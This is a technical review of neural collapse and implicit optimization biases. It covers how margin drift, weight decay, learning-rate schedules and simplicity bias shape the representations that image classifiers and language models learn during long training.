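Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image network on seven datasets and kept training them long after the training error reached zero. They tracked the vectors that the final linear layer turns into logits, and observed a set of changes called neural collapse. The vectors of training images with the same label merged into their average. Once the overall average was subtracted, the averages for different labels became equally long and equally far apart. With $K$ labels, the cosine between any two of them approached $-1/(K-1)$, the widest separation possible for all pairs at once. The averages form an equilateral triangle when there are three labels and a regular tetrahedron when there are four. The output weights for each label also lined up with that label's average.

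Collapse is closely related to margin maximization. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, introduced a model that treats every last-layer vector as a free variable, as if the earlier layers could produce any vector for any input. For this model, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, prove that the margin before dividing out the scale is at most

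$$\frac{\|W\|^2 + \|H\|^2}{2(K-1)\sqrt{n}},$$

where $W$ holds the output weights, $H$ holds the last-layer vectors, and $n$ is the number of examples per label. Only a collapsed arrangement with $\|W\| = \|H\|$ reaches this bound.

They also describe an arrangement that classifies everything correctly but isn't collapsed, with four labels at the corners of a square. We can read the corners, in order, as red circle, red square, blue square and blue circle. Neighbours then share one attribute and opposite corners share none, as they would if a network's vectors encoded only colour and shape. The square's margin is 2, compared with 2.67 for a tetrahedron with the same total squared norm.

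When the weights form a square, the gradient only makes them longer. But the square is a saddle point once the scale is divided out, so a small disturbance that raises one diagonal and lowers the other lets training bend it into a tetrahedron. Ji and colleagues prove that every arrangement except the best one has such an escape direction, and conclude that gradient flow on cross-entropy leads to collapse without any penalty.

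### Collapse with and without weight decay

Weight decay makes collapse easier to explain. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proves that with weight decay, collapsed arrangements are the only global minima of the free-vector model. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) extends the link between weight decay and collapse to wide networks. Papyan and colleagues also used weight decay in their experiments.

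In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) prove that a form of collapse can occur in a two-layer network without weight decay. While the weights are still tiny, the hidden neurons align with the data so that the vectors of different classes become perpendicular. Later, the bias toward large margins moves the vectors of each class onto a single line, though their lengths can still differ. The proof requires inputs with different labels to be negatively correlated, which largely rules out the kind of similarity that a red circle and a red square share.

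Without weight decay, collapse may be too slow to see in practice. Ji and colleagues trained a ResNet on two image datasets without weight decay, and all their measures moved toward collapse. But *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) concluded from about 3,900 runs that weight decay is essential for seeing collapse within a practical training time. The form of weight decay also mattered. Adam with the weight decay penalty included in its gradient produced collapse, while AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step, usually did not.

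Part of their theoretical argument is weaker than it looks. Collapse seems to require that the output weight vectors sum to zero. Under stochastic gradient descent, only weight decay can bring the sum to zero, because the cross-entropy gradient never changes it. But collapse concerns the directions of the vectors, and if the weights grow without limit, a constant sum becomes negligible compared with them. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and Zhao, Cheng and colleagues allow that collapse might eventually occur without weight decay.

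### Three languages with hidden categories

A language model learns to predict the next word. Long passages of text almost never repeat, so each long context usually appears with only one continuation, and the labels alone don't show that two contexts are similar. To study how models still learn such similarities, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis built three artificial languages whose inputs share hidden categories, although each input has only one correct answer in the training data.

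The first language has two colours and four shapes, and each of the eight combinations is a separate label. Each of the 800 training examples consists of a unique ID, a colour word such as "dark red" and a shape word such as "small circle". The input never includes the general categories "red" and "circle".

To follow the model's internal geometry, they computed the inner product of the last-layer vectors for every pair of examples. They then measured how well this 800-by-800 table correlated with two reference tables. One counts shared attributes and the other records only whether the labels match. For a red circle, the reference values are as follows:

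| Compared with | Number of examples | Shared attributes | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circles | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Other red shapes | 300 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circles | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Other blue shapes | 300 | 0 | 0 |

Over 10,000 epochs, the correlation with the attribute table rose early and then fell, while the correlation with the label table kept increasing. In the largest model, the attribute pattern was clear at epoch 30. Some models reached a correlation close to 1, so the hidden categories accounted for nearly all the structure in their vectors.

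The size of the fall is hard to interpret on its own because the two reference tables overlap. Examples with the same label also share both attributes, which gives the tables a correlation of $5/7$, or about 0.71. Even a perfectly collapsed model would therefore have that correlation with the attribute table. To address this, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels, and the semantic structure still rose and fell.

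In the second language, sentences follow a fixed template, and the categories of the subject and verb together determine the category of the missing object. Some verb categories are much more common than others, so the label table has to allow for unequal frequencies. In the third language, sentences have a tree structure marked by brackets. The tree determines which earlier word the last word must match in category.

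### Larger models gain more structure and lose more

In the first language, the models had between one and eight layers and vectors of 4 to 64 dimensions. The largest models showed the strongest semantic structure early on and came closest to collapse later. A shortage of dimensions therefore can't explain why semantic structure appears, but it can prevent the structure from fading. After centring, the colour-and-shape arrangement needs four dimensions and eight equally separated labels need seven, so a model with four dimensions can fit only the colour-and-shape arrangement.

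Width also mattered more than depth in the other two languages. In the second, wider models gained more semantic structure and then moved further toward the label-based arrangement, although some similarities between different labels remained. In the third, semantic structure peaked later and faded less. Models with 64 or 128 dimensions lost much of it, while models with 8 or 16 kept most of it. Traces of the structure were still visible at epoch 10,000. This language has 16 labels, so models with 8 dimensions could not have collapsed completely.

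### Why shared attributes come first

To explain the early phase, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis replace the transformer with a much simpler model:

$$\text{logits} = W\,\frac{Hx}{\|Hx\|}.$$

The input $x$ marks which features are present, and each column of $H$ is the vector for one feature. The model adds up the vectors for the features present, rescales the sum to length 1 and multiplies it by the output weights $W$. The theoretical analysis fixes $W$ to the collapsed arrangement and trains only $H$. It also uses the same feature "red" for every red example, ignoring shades.

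At the start, the model gives all labels similar probabilities. The gradient therefore pushes each example's vector toward the output weights of its own label. But all red examples share the column for "red", so this column receives the sum of their pushes. If there are $m$ examples per label and $w_\ell$ is the output weight vector for label $\ell$, the first step moves the vector of a red circle approximately along

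$$w_{\text{red circle}} + m\Bigl(2\,w_{\text{red circle}} + \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\Bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the four labels that share exactly one attribute with it. The first term comes from the example's unique ID. With $m = 100$, the red circle's own label has weight 201, the four related labels have weight 100 each, and the other three have weight 0. This is almost exactly the 2, 1, 0 pattern of the attribute table. The similarities between these first changes have a correlation of about 0.95 with the table. It isn't 1 because half the examples share a colour but only a quarter share a shape, so colour has a stronger influence.

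The theorem covers only this first step, and assumes that the initial vectors have similar lengths and are nearly unrelated to their correct labels. But the same sharing also affects later steps, through the spectral bias described earlier. In this model, the matrix of inner products between inputs has eigenvalue $1 + 4m$ for differences in colour, $1 + 2m$ for differences in shape, and 1 for anything specific to a combination, such as what separates red circles from the sum of "red" and "circle". With $m = 100$, the gradient signal is multiplied by 401 for colour and 201 for shape, but only by 1 for combinations. This suggests why the semantic arrangement forms quickly and lasts for a while.

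For the late phase, they prove that if gradient descent reaches a global minimum, the rescaled vectors are fully collapsed. Without the rescaling, semantic structure remains even at convergence, so cross-entropy and one-answer labels don't always lead to collapse. Whether collapse occurs also depends on the parameterization.

In this simplified model, collapse also depends on memorizing the IDs. Adding a colour vector to a shape vector can't produce eight equally separated directions, so the ID vectors have to supply the rest. A new red circle with an unfamiliar ID would have a vector based mainly on its colour and shape, even after the training examples had collapsed. A transformer can combine colour and shape nonlinearly, so its collapse doesn't have to depend on the IDs.

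### Whether implicit bias alone removes the structure

The transformers were trained with Adam, and the description of the training settings doesn't mention weight decay. For the first language, each step used all 800 examples, so minibatch noise can't have caused the semantic structure to fade. The simplified model gives cleaner evidence because it used plain gradient descent on all 40 examples for 100,000 steps. Semantic structure also rose and faded in that model, whether or not $W$ was trained, so an explicit regularizer appears to be unnecessary.

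However, not every version of the fading is an implicit bias in the sense of the first section. If $W$ is fixed, the logits can't grow, and the minimum loss with eight labels is about 1.22. An arrangement that matches the attribute table has a loss of about 1.48, so moving away from it is ordinary loss reduction. Similarly, the third language's rule determines the category of the last word but not the exact word, so the model must learn details of individual sentences to reduce the loss further.

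The first language with trainable output weights provides the strongest case for an implicit bias. Colour and shape together identify every label, so the semantic arrangement could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero if the output weights grew. Training then favours collapse because it gives a larger margin for the same total norm, just as the tetrahedron gives a larger margin than the square. For the transformers, this explanation is only an analogy, because the theorems about collapse without weight decay apply to gradient flow, and Adam can favour a different margin.

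### Losing a geometry without losing an ability

The experiments with the three languages track similarities between training examples, not accuracy, so they don't show that the models became worse at anything. In image classifiers, accuracy usually improves during collapse. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy was higher at the end of training than when the training error first vanished in 18 of 21 cases. The largest drop, on ImageNet, was from 65.0% to 62.4%. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out images hardly changed when they moved gradually from AdamW to Adam, although collapse became much stronger.

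Collapse doesn't necessarily erase the information either. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet on the five labels. The network's vectors first formed ten clusters and later collapsed into five, but small differences remained within each cluster. By grouping the vectors according to these differences, Yang and colleagues recovered the original ten classes with 93% accuracy on test images. The differences were still visible after 1,000 epochs, even though the runs used weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights.

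Earlier layers can keep more of the semantic structure. In the first artificial language, semantic similarities often remained in early and middle layers while the last layer became more label-based. In the other two, the upper layers often showed both semantic and label-based structure. However, *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, 2023) found some collapse in most hidden layers of image classifiers, typically more in deeper ones.

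The network could still get worse at some things, especially learning something new from a few examples. Suppose we train a new output layer to tell red from blue, using only circles, and then test it on squares. In the semantic arrangement, the difference between red and blue circles points along the colour direction, so the new layer also works for squares. In the fully collapsed arrangement, this difference is perpendicular to the vectors for both red and blue squares, so the new layer gives them the same score. But if we train the new layer on all eight combinations, it can separate the colours perfectly in either arrangement, so testing it that way would not reveal the loss.

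Evidence on such transfer is mixed. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse performance, including on new tasks. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) found that an image network's last hidden layer was more collapsed than the layer before it, but better for learning new classes from five examples each. This compares layers of one trained network, so it doesn't show how the ability changes during training. Repeating the circle-and-square test at several points in one training run would show whether an ability fades along with the geometry.

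## Whether these mechanisms operate in large language model training

The models in the previous section learned artificial languages in which every input had one correct next word, and some trained on the same 800 examples thousands of times. Large language models usually train on a very large body of text only once or a few times, and several next words are often plausible. Developers also use weight decay, normalization layers and a learning rate that shrinks toward the end of training. These practices weaken some of the biases described so far and replace others. Language models learn simple word statistics first and later depart from them, but most of that change looks like ordinary loss reduction.

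### Words that can follow and words that never do

Suppose that in the training text "doctor" follows a certain context three times out of four, "lawyer" follows it once in four, and "run" never does. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies. To match the first two, the logit for "doctor" has to exceed the logit for "lawyer" by $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, a finite gap. For the probability of "run" to be exactly zero, its logit would have to fall infinitely far below the others. If gradient flow acts directly on the three logits and they start equal, the ratio of the first two probabilities is within about 0.1% of its target of 3 at $t = 1{,}000$, but the probability of "run" falls only like $2/(3t)$.

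Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, proved a general version. The model multiplies a fixed vector $h_j$ for each context by a trainable matrix $W$, which has one row $w_z$ for each word $z$. One part of $W$ settles at a finite value $W^*$, determined by the conditions

$$(w_z - w_{z'})\cdot h_j = \log\frac{p_{j,z}}{p_{j,z'}}$$

for all words $z$ and $z'$ that follow context $j$ with frequencies $p_{j,z}$ and $p_{j,z'}$. In the remaining directions, the weights grow without limit and turn toward the solution with the largest margin between words that follow a context and words that never do. After long training,

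$$W(t) \approx W^* + R(t)\,\hat W,$$

where $\hat W$ is this maximum-margin direction and $R(t)$ keeps growing. Uncertainty about the next word therefore confines the margin drift to part of the problem.

The theorem assumes that the model can match every frequency arbitrarily closely. This is possible if the context vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as distinct contexts. Large language models have far fewer dimensions than contexts, although Thrampoulidis notes that nonlinear networks may not need so many.

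In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) let the context vectors change too. They followed the solution as a weight penalty shrinks to zero, as a stand-in for long training by gradient descent. The growing part of the logits then depends only on which words follow which contexts, not on how often. Two contexts that allow only "doctor" and "lawyer" end up with vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, even if one strongly favours "doctor" and the other "lawyer". A four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 words showed this pattern once its loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible value. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) adds that broader concepts appear as the principal components of a table recording which words follow which contexts.

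In the linear model, this drift can't change what the model has learned about the training contexts, because $\hat W$ leaves the ratios set by $W^*$ unchanged. But for a new context, $W^*$ may favour one word and $\hat W$ another, and the model will favour the second word once $R(t)$ is large enough. If $R(t)$ grows logarithmically, as the lead over "run" does, reaching that point could take far longer than any training run.

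### Contexts that occur only once

Long contexts rarely repeat, which motivated the artificial languages of Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis. At most positions in long-context training, the context therefore has only one observed next word, though Thrampoulidis considers it essentially impossible in practice for this to be true of every context. With only one observed next word, there are no frequencies to match. If the model can tell all the contexts apart, its logits can grow without limit everywhere, as in ordinary classification.

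Which description applies depends on how easily the model can separate similar contexts. Suppose two contexts have the vectors $h + d$ and $h - d$, where $h$ and $d$ are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 0.01. One context precedes "doctor" and the other "lawyer". For a linear model, the kernel's eigenvalue for what the contexts share is 10,000 times the eigenvalue for their difference. Because of the spectral bias described earlier, the model quickly learns to give both words equal probability in both contexts, but takes about 10,000 times as long to learn which word follows which context.

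A model trained in a single pass over its text rarely has time to memorize it. Each context appears once, and similar contexts with different next words then pull the logits back. Memorizing the first example also does little to reduce the loss on later ones. So the first of the five conditions, room for two solutions, is harder to meet than in grokking experiments. Over many passes, the model has time to learn the small differences between similar contexts, and a memorizing solution could replace one based on frequencies.

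Because the next token in a text is often uncertain, training also involves something like the label noise described earlier, which could in theory push a model toward flatter solutions. But that theory applies to a network that has already reached a set of minima, and a language model's loss is usually still falling when training ends.

### Weight norms that grow without larger margins

Growing weights are easy to mistake for margin drift. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, examined 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. Its weight norm grew like $\sqrt t$. They compared two explanations:

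- If the updates point along the weights, as in the late training of homogeneous networks, T5's learning-rate schedule allows growth as fast as about $e^{\sqrt t}$.
- If the updates are perpendicular to the weights, the squared norm increases by the squared step length each time. With steps of nearly constant length, the norm then grows like $\sqrt t$.

The measurements support the second explanation. The cosine between updates and weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell toward zero. But in the small networks of Prieto and colleagues, the cosine between updates and the direction that only enlarges the logits reached 0.9. T5's norm growth is therefore poor evidence of margin drift.

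Merrill and colleagues also found that the cosine between successive checkpoints quickly approached 1, and suggested that the direction of the weights converges. A random walk would give the same result even though its direction doesn't converge. After $t$ perpendicular steps of equal length, the cosine between one position and the next is $\sqrt{t/(t+1)}$, which is 0.995 at $t = 100$, but the cosine between the positions at $t = 50$ and $t = 100$ is only 0.71.

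Normalization layers explain why perpendicular updates are common. When such a layer comes directly after a weight matrix, multiplying the matrix by a positive constant doesn't change the output, so the gradient has no component along the weights. The norm can grow a great deal without changing the size of the logits, but this growth slows learning, because a step of fixed length turns a long weight vector less than a short one.

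Norm growth may still have an effect of its own. Merrill and colleagues prove that if all the weights grow at the same rate, a network approaches a "saturated" version of itself, in which each attention head either picks out the best-matching positions or averages over many. To see how close trained models were to saturation, they multiplied the weights by 1,000. In XLNet, another language model, the final-layer vectors before and after scaling had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, compared with about zero in an untrained copy. This is consistent with an implicit bias toward saturation, but they didn't test whether saturation disappears when the norm is kept from growing.

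### Weight decay as a control on step size

In a normalized layer, weight decay can't act as a simple preference for small weights, because the function doesn't depend on their size. Suppose each update is perpendicular to the weights and has length $s$. The norm settles where this lengthening balances the decay, at $s^2 = 2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2$, and each step then turns the weights by about

$$\frac{s}{\|w\|} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

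radians. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical $\lambda$ for language models. With a learning rate of 0.001, the angle is about 0.8 degrees per step. Without weight decay, it shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ and falls below 0.8 degrees after about 5,000 steps. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) similarly describes weight decay as bringing all normalized layers to the same ratio of gradient to weight.

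Measurements from a larger training run are consistent with this. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that the attention weights of a model with 1.2 billion parameters grew while the learning rate rose at the start of training and shrank as it fell. The steady growth of T5's weights is therefore not a general rule for language models. Without weight decay, the weights grew, their direction changed more slowly, and the loss was lower at first but higher at the end.

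*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model with and without weight decay. In the run without it, they adjusted only the learning rate, so that updates had the same size relative to the weights as in the other run. The two loss curves then matched, though the learning rate had to rise to about 0.04. So a learning-rate schedule can reproduce weight decay's effect on the loss without limiting the weights. The experiment compared only losses, so a probe could still find that the two models learned different solutions.

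*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that relatively large weight decay can greatly speed up short runs. This also makes more sense if weight decay controls the size of the steps.

Weight decay directly weakens one early bias, the tendency to stay close to the initial features. With the values above, AdamW shrinks the initial weights' contribution to less than 1% of its original size after 50,000 steps. A network can't stay close to its initial features for that long unless its updates keep rebuilding them. The lazy regime might still describe the start of pretraining, but not a long run at this learning rate.

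### Less movement at the end of training

A shrinking learning rate makes it harder for training to last long enough for these mechanisms to operate. If the learning rate follows a half cosine down to zero, the last tenth of the steps contributes only 0.16% of the summed learning rate. Label-noise drift slows even more, since its speed depends on $\eta^2$. Weight decay also weakens as the learning rate falls, sometimes faster than the learning rate itself. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) notes that Thinking Machines Lab trained its large model Inkling with a decay step proportional to $\lambda\eta^2$, so when the learning rate is a tenth of its peak, the decay step is a hundredth of its peak.

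The same paper reports that developers of the most advanced models are moving from AdamW to Muon. Muon removed some of the intermediate solutions in the simplified networks described earlier, so results on the order of learning under AdamW may not apply to models trained with Muon.

Developers also limit the logits, but the common methods limit different things. The z-loss penalizes the square of $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. A model can keep this quantity at zero while pushing the wrong logits down indefinitely, so the penalty doesn't bound the margin. Soft-capping replaces each logit $z$ with $c\tanh(z/c)$. This bounds the margin, but with $c = 30$ and 100,000 words, the correct word can still lead all the others combined by about 48, well past the 32-bit limit of 16.6 for softmax collapse. Query-key clipping shrinks the query and key weights when attention scores get too large, which limits how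 sharply a head can focus on one position but not the size of the output logits. For most words, uncertainty about what comes next probably limits the logits sooner than any of these methods.

### Word statistics that models match and then abandon

The clearest direct evidence of an early solution fading in language models comes from *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* by Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024). They studied Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints from throughout training. To probe the models, they generated two kinds of nonsense text. One matched only the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and the other also matched the frequencies of adjacent pairs.

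The models' loss on both kinds of text fell to a low between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. The second fall seems to come from in-context learning. Early in training, the largest model's loss was the same at every position in a sequence, but later in training it decreased along the sequence, as if the model was inferring the statistics from the text. In smaller models, the loss appeared to rise again late in training. Different random seeds gave nearly the same curves, and a longer warmup (the initial period of rising learning rate) didn't consistently change their shape.

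This meets the conditions for an early preference and, on the probe, for displacement. But a model that predicts text from only token and pair frequencies has a high loss on real text, and learning to use longer contexts lowers it. Loss reduction is the easiest explanation for the early rise, much as it is for the fading in Turnbull and Simon's fixed-feature models. The models may also have kept the frequencies while giving more weight to longer patterns, which are misleading in nonsense text. Belrose and colleagues suggest that more complex features eventually eclipse the simple ones, and that larger models have enough capacity to keep both. They didn't vary the optimizer or weight decay in the Pythia runs, so their results don't isolate an implicit bias.

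Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, extended this to more complex statistics. They made three altered copies of a collection of children's stories, keeping only interactions among at most 3, 9 or 33 words. A transformer trained on the original stories stopped improving on the first copy after about 10,000 steps and on the second after about 30,000, but was still improving on the third at 100,000. The loss on the simpler copies levelled off but didn't rise. The experiment therefore shows that the transformer learned simpler interactions first and kept them as it learned more complex ones, as in the two-mode linear network.

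Rende and colleagues derive part of this order from gradient flow in a simplified two-layer model. If all the weights start at zero, only the last layer can begin to learn, and it learns pairwise interactions. More complex interactions can then make this first solution unstable, so the other layer starts to learn too. The experiments on stories are consistent with the implicit bias derived for this model, but they don't isolate it.

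Varying the scale of the initial weights gives stronger evidence about the order of learning. Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, trained a two-layer transformer on a mixture of addition problems and problems with arbitrary answers that it had to memorize. When the model started from small weights, it learned the additions first and could also solve unseen combinations. When it started from large weights, it learned both kinds at about the same rate and didn't generalize. Only the initial scale differed, so the experiment isolates an implicit bias, but only in the early preference, as the model never lost its first solution.

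### Delayed generalization in pretraining

Two recent studies looked for something like grokking in pretraining, the main phase of training on general text. In one, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model trained in close to a single pass over its data. They counted a training sample as memorized once its loss stayed low for the rest of training, and measured general ability on standard benchmarks. Scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorized many samples, and the improvement started later for mathematics and code than for common-sense questions.

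They also paired groups of training samples with groups of related benchmark questions, and found a sharp delayed improvement in each pair. However, they had grouped the questions by the step after which the model consistently answered them correctly, so some of the sharpness comes from this grouping. Their use of "memorized" is also unusual, because a model can have a low loss on a sample it hasn't seen yet.

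Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li, Fan and Zhou fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone. Muckatira and colleagues instead tested grammar directly, checking whether a model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. They compared sentences whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text with sentences whose key phrase did not.

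In models with 60 million parameters, accuracy reached 80% on the first group 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the second for five of the six grammatical patterns that met the criteria. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce these delays. But phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which the model learns sooner anyway, and random splits don't control for that.

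Both studies' results are consistent with an early bias toward familiar examples. But neither study changed the optimizer, the initial weights or the weight decay, so they don't show that an implicit bias caused the later improvement. Both also concern abilities that models gain rather than lose. Longer training doesn't always lead to generalization either. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a 10-million-parameter transformer that learned most of its arithmetic training problems but still got all 40 held-out ones wrong after 1.5 million steps.

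### Many passes and fine-tuning

Many passes over a small dataset create conditions closer to those in the theory. Lin, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*, trained a 125-million-parameter model to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts. They tested it on questions from the training set with the facts changed so that the correct answer was reversed. A model gets these right if it reasons from the facts and wrong if it has memorized an answer for each question.

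When the loss covered only the answers, the model scored close to 100% on the probe at first, then gradually lost the rule as it memorized the training answers. When the loss covered every word, including the unpredictable ones, accuracy stayed close to 100% for a long time.

This is the strongest example here of a language model losing a good solution while the data stay the same. Both solutions can answer every training question, so an implicit bias may have caused the switch. But memorizing may also have reduced an error that the rule left, as Singh and colleagues suspect for copying. Lin and colleagues attribute the protective effect of the full loss to noise from the unpredictable words. The full loss also slows learning, so it may only have postponed memorization. The comparison shows that the choice of loss matters, but doesn't isolate a bias of the optimizer.

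Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) often involves several passes too. But it usually uses different data from the original training, so the loss of an earlier ability is not a solution switch in the sense used here. Lin and colleagues found that models trained with the full loss forgot more of their original task during fine-tuning than models trained only on answers, even though the full-loss models had kept the rule longer when the data stayed the same.

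The learning rate in that fine-tuning experiment was only 0.000002. At that rate, even a weight decay of 0.1 would take about 5 million steps to shrink the existing weights to 37% of their size. Weight decay therefore has little effect in such runs. Implicit biases could matter more, but the weights may also move too little for a slow drift to change the solution.

### Branching from one checkpoint

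A controlled experiment could separate these explanations by continuing training from a single checkpoint in several ways. The small Pythia models are good candidates, because their checkpoints are public and their loss on nonsense text seems to rise late in training. Researchers could start just before that rise and train four copies on the same data in the same order:

- The first copy continues unchanged.
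- The second trains without weight decay, with its learning rate adjusted to keep the updates the same size relative to the weights.
- The third trains with a small additional loss that preserves its performance on the nonsense text.
- The fourth trains with its logits held at a fixed average size.

The third copy is used for the first section's test for an implicit bias. If the third copy keeps the ability and matches the first copy's loss on real text, a bias in training must have favoured losing the ability. If its loss on real text stays higher even with longer training, ordinary loss reduction is the better explanation.

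The second copy shows whether that bias depends on weight decay. If the ability fades in that copy too, the fading doesn't require an explicit penalty on the weights. The fourth copy shows whether growing logits drive the change, as they do in a linear classifier. The experiment would need several random seeds, since a late rise in loss can be smaller than the variation between runs.
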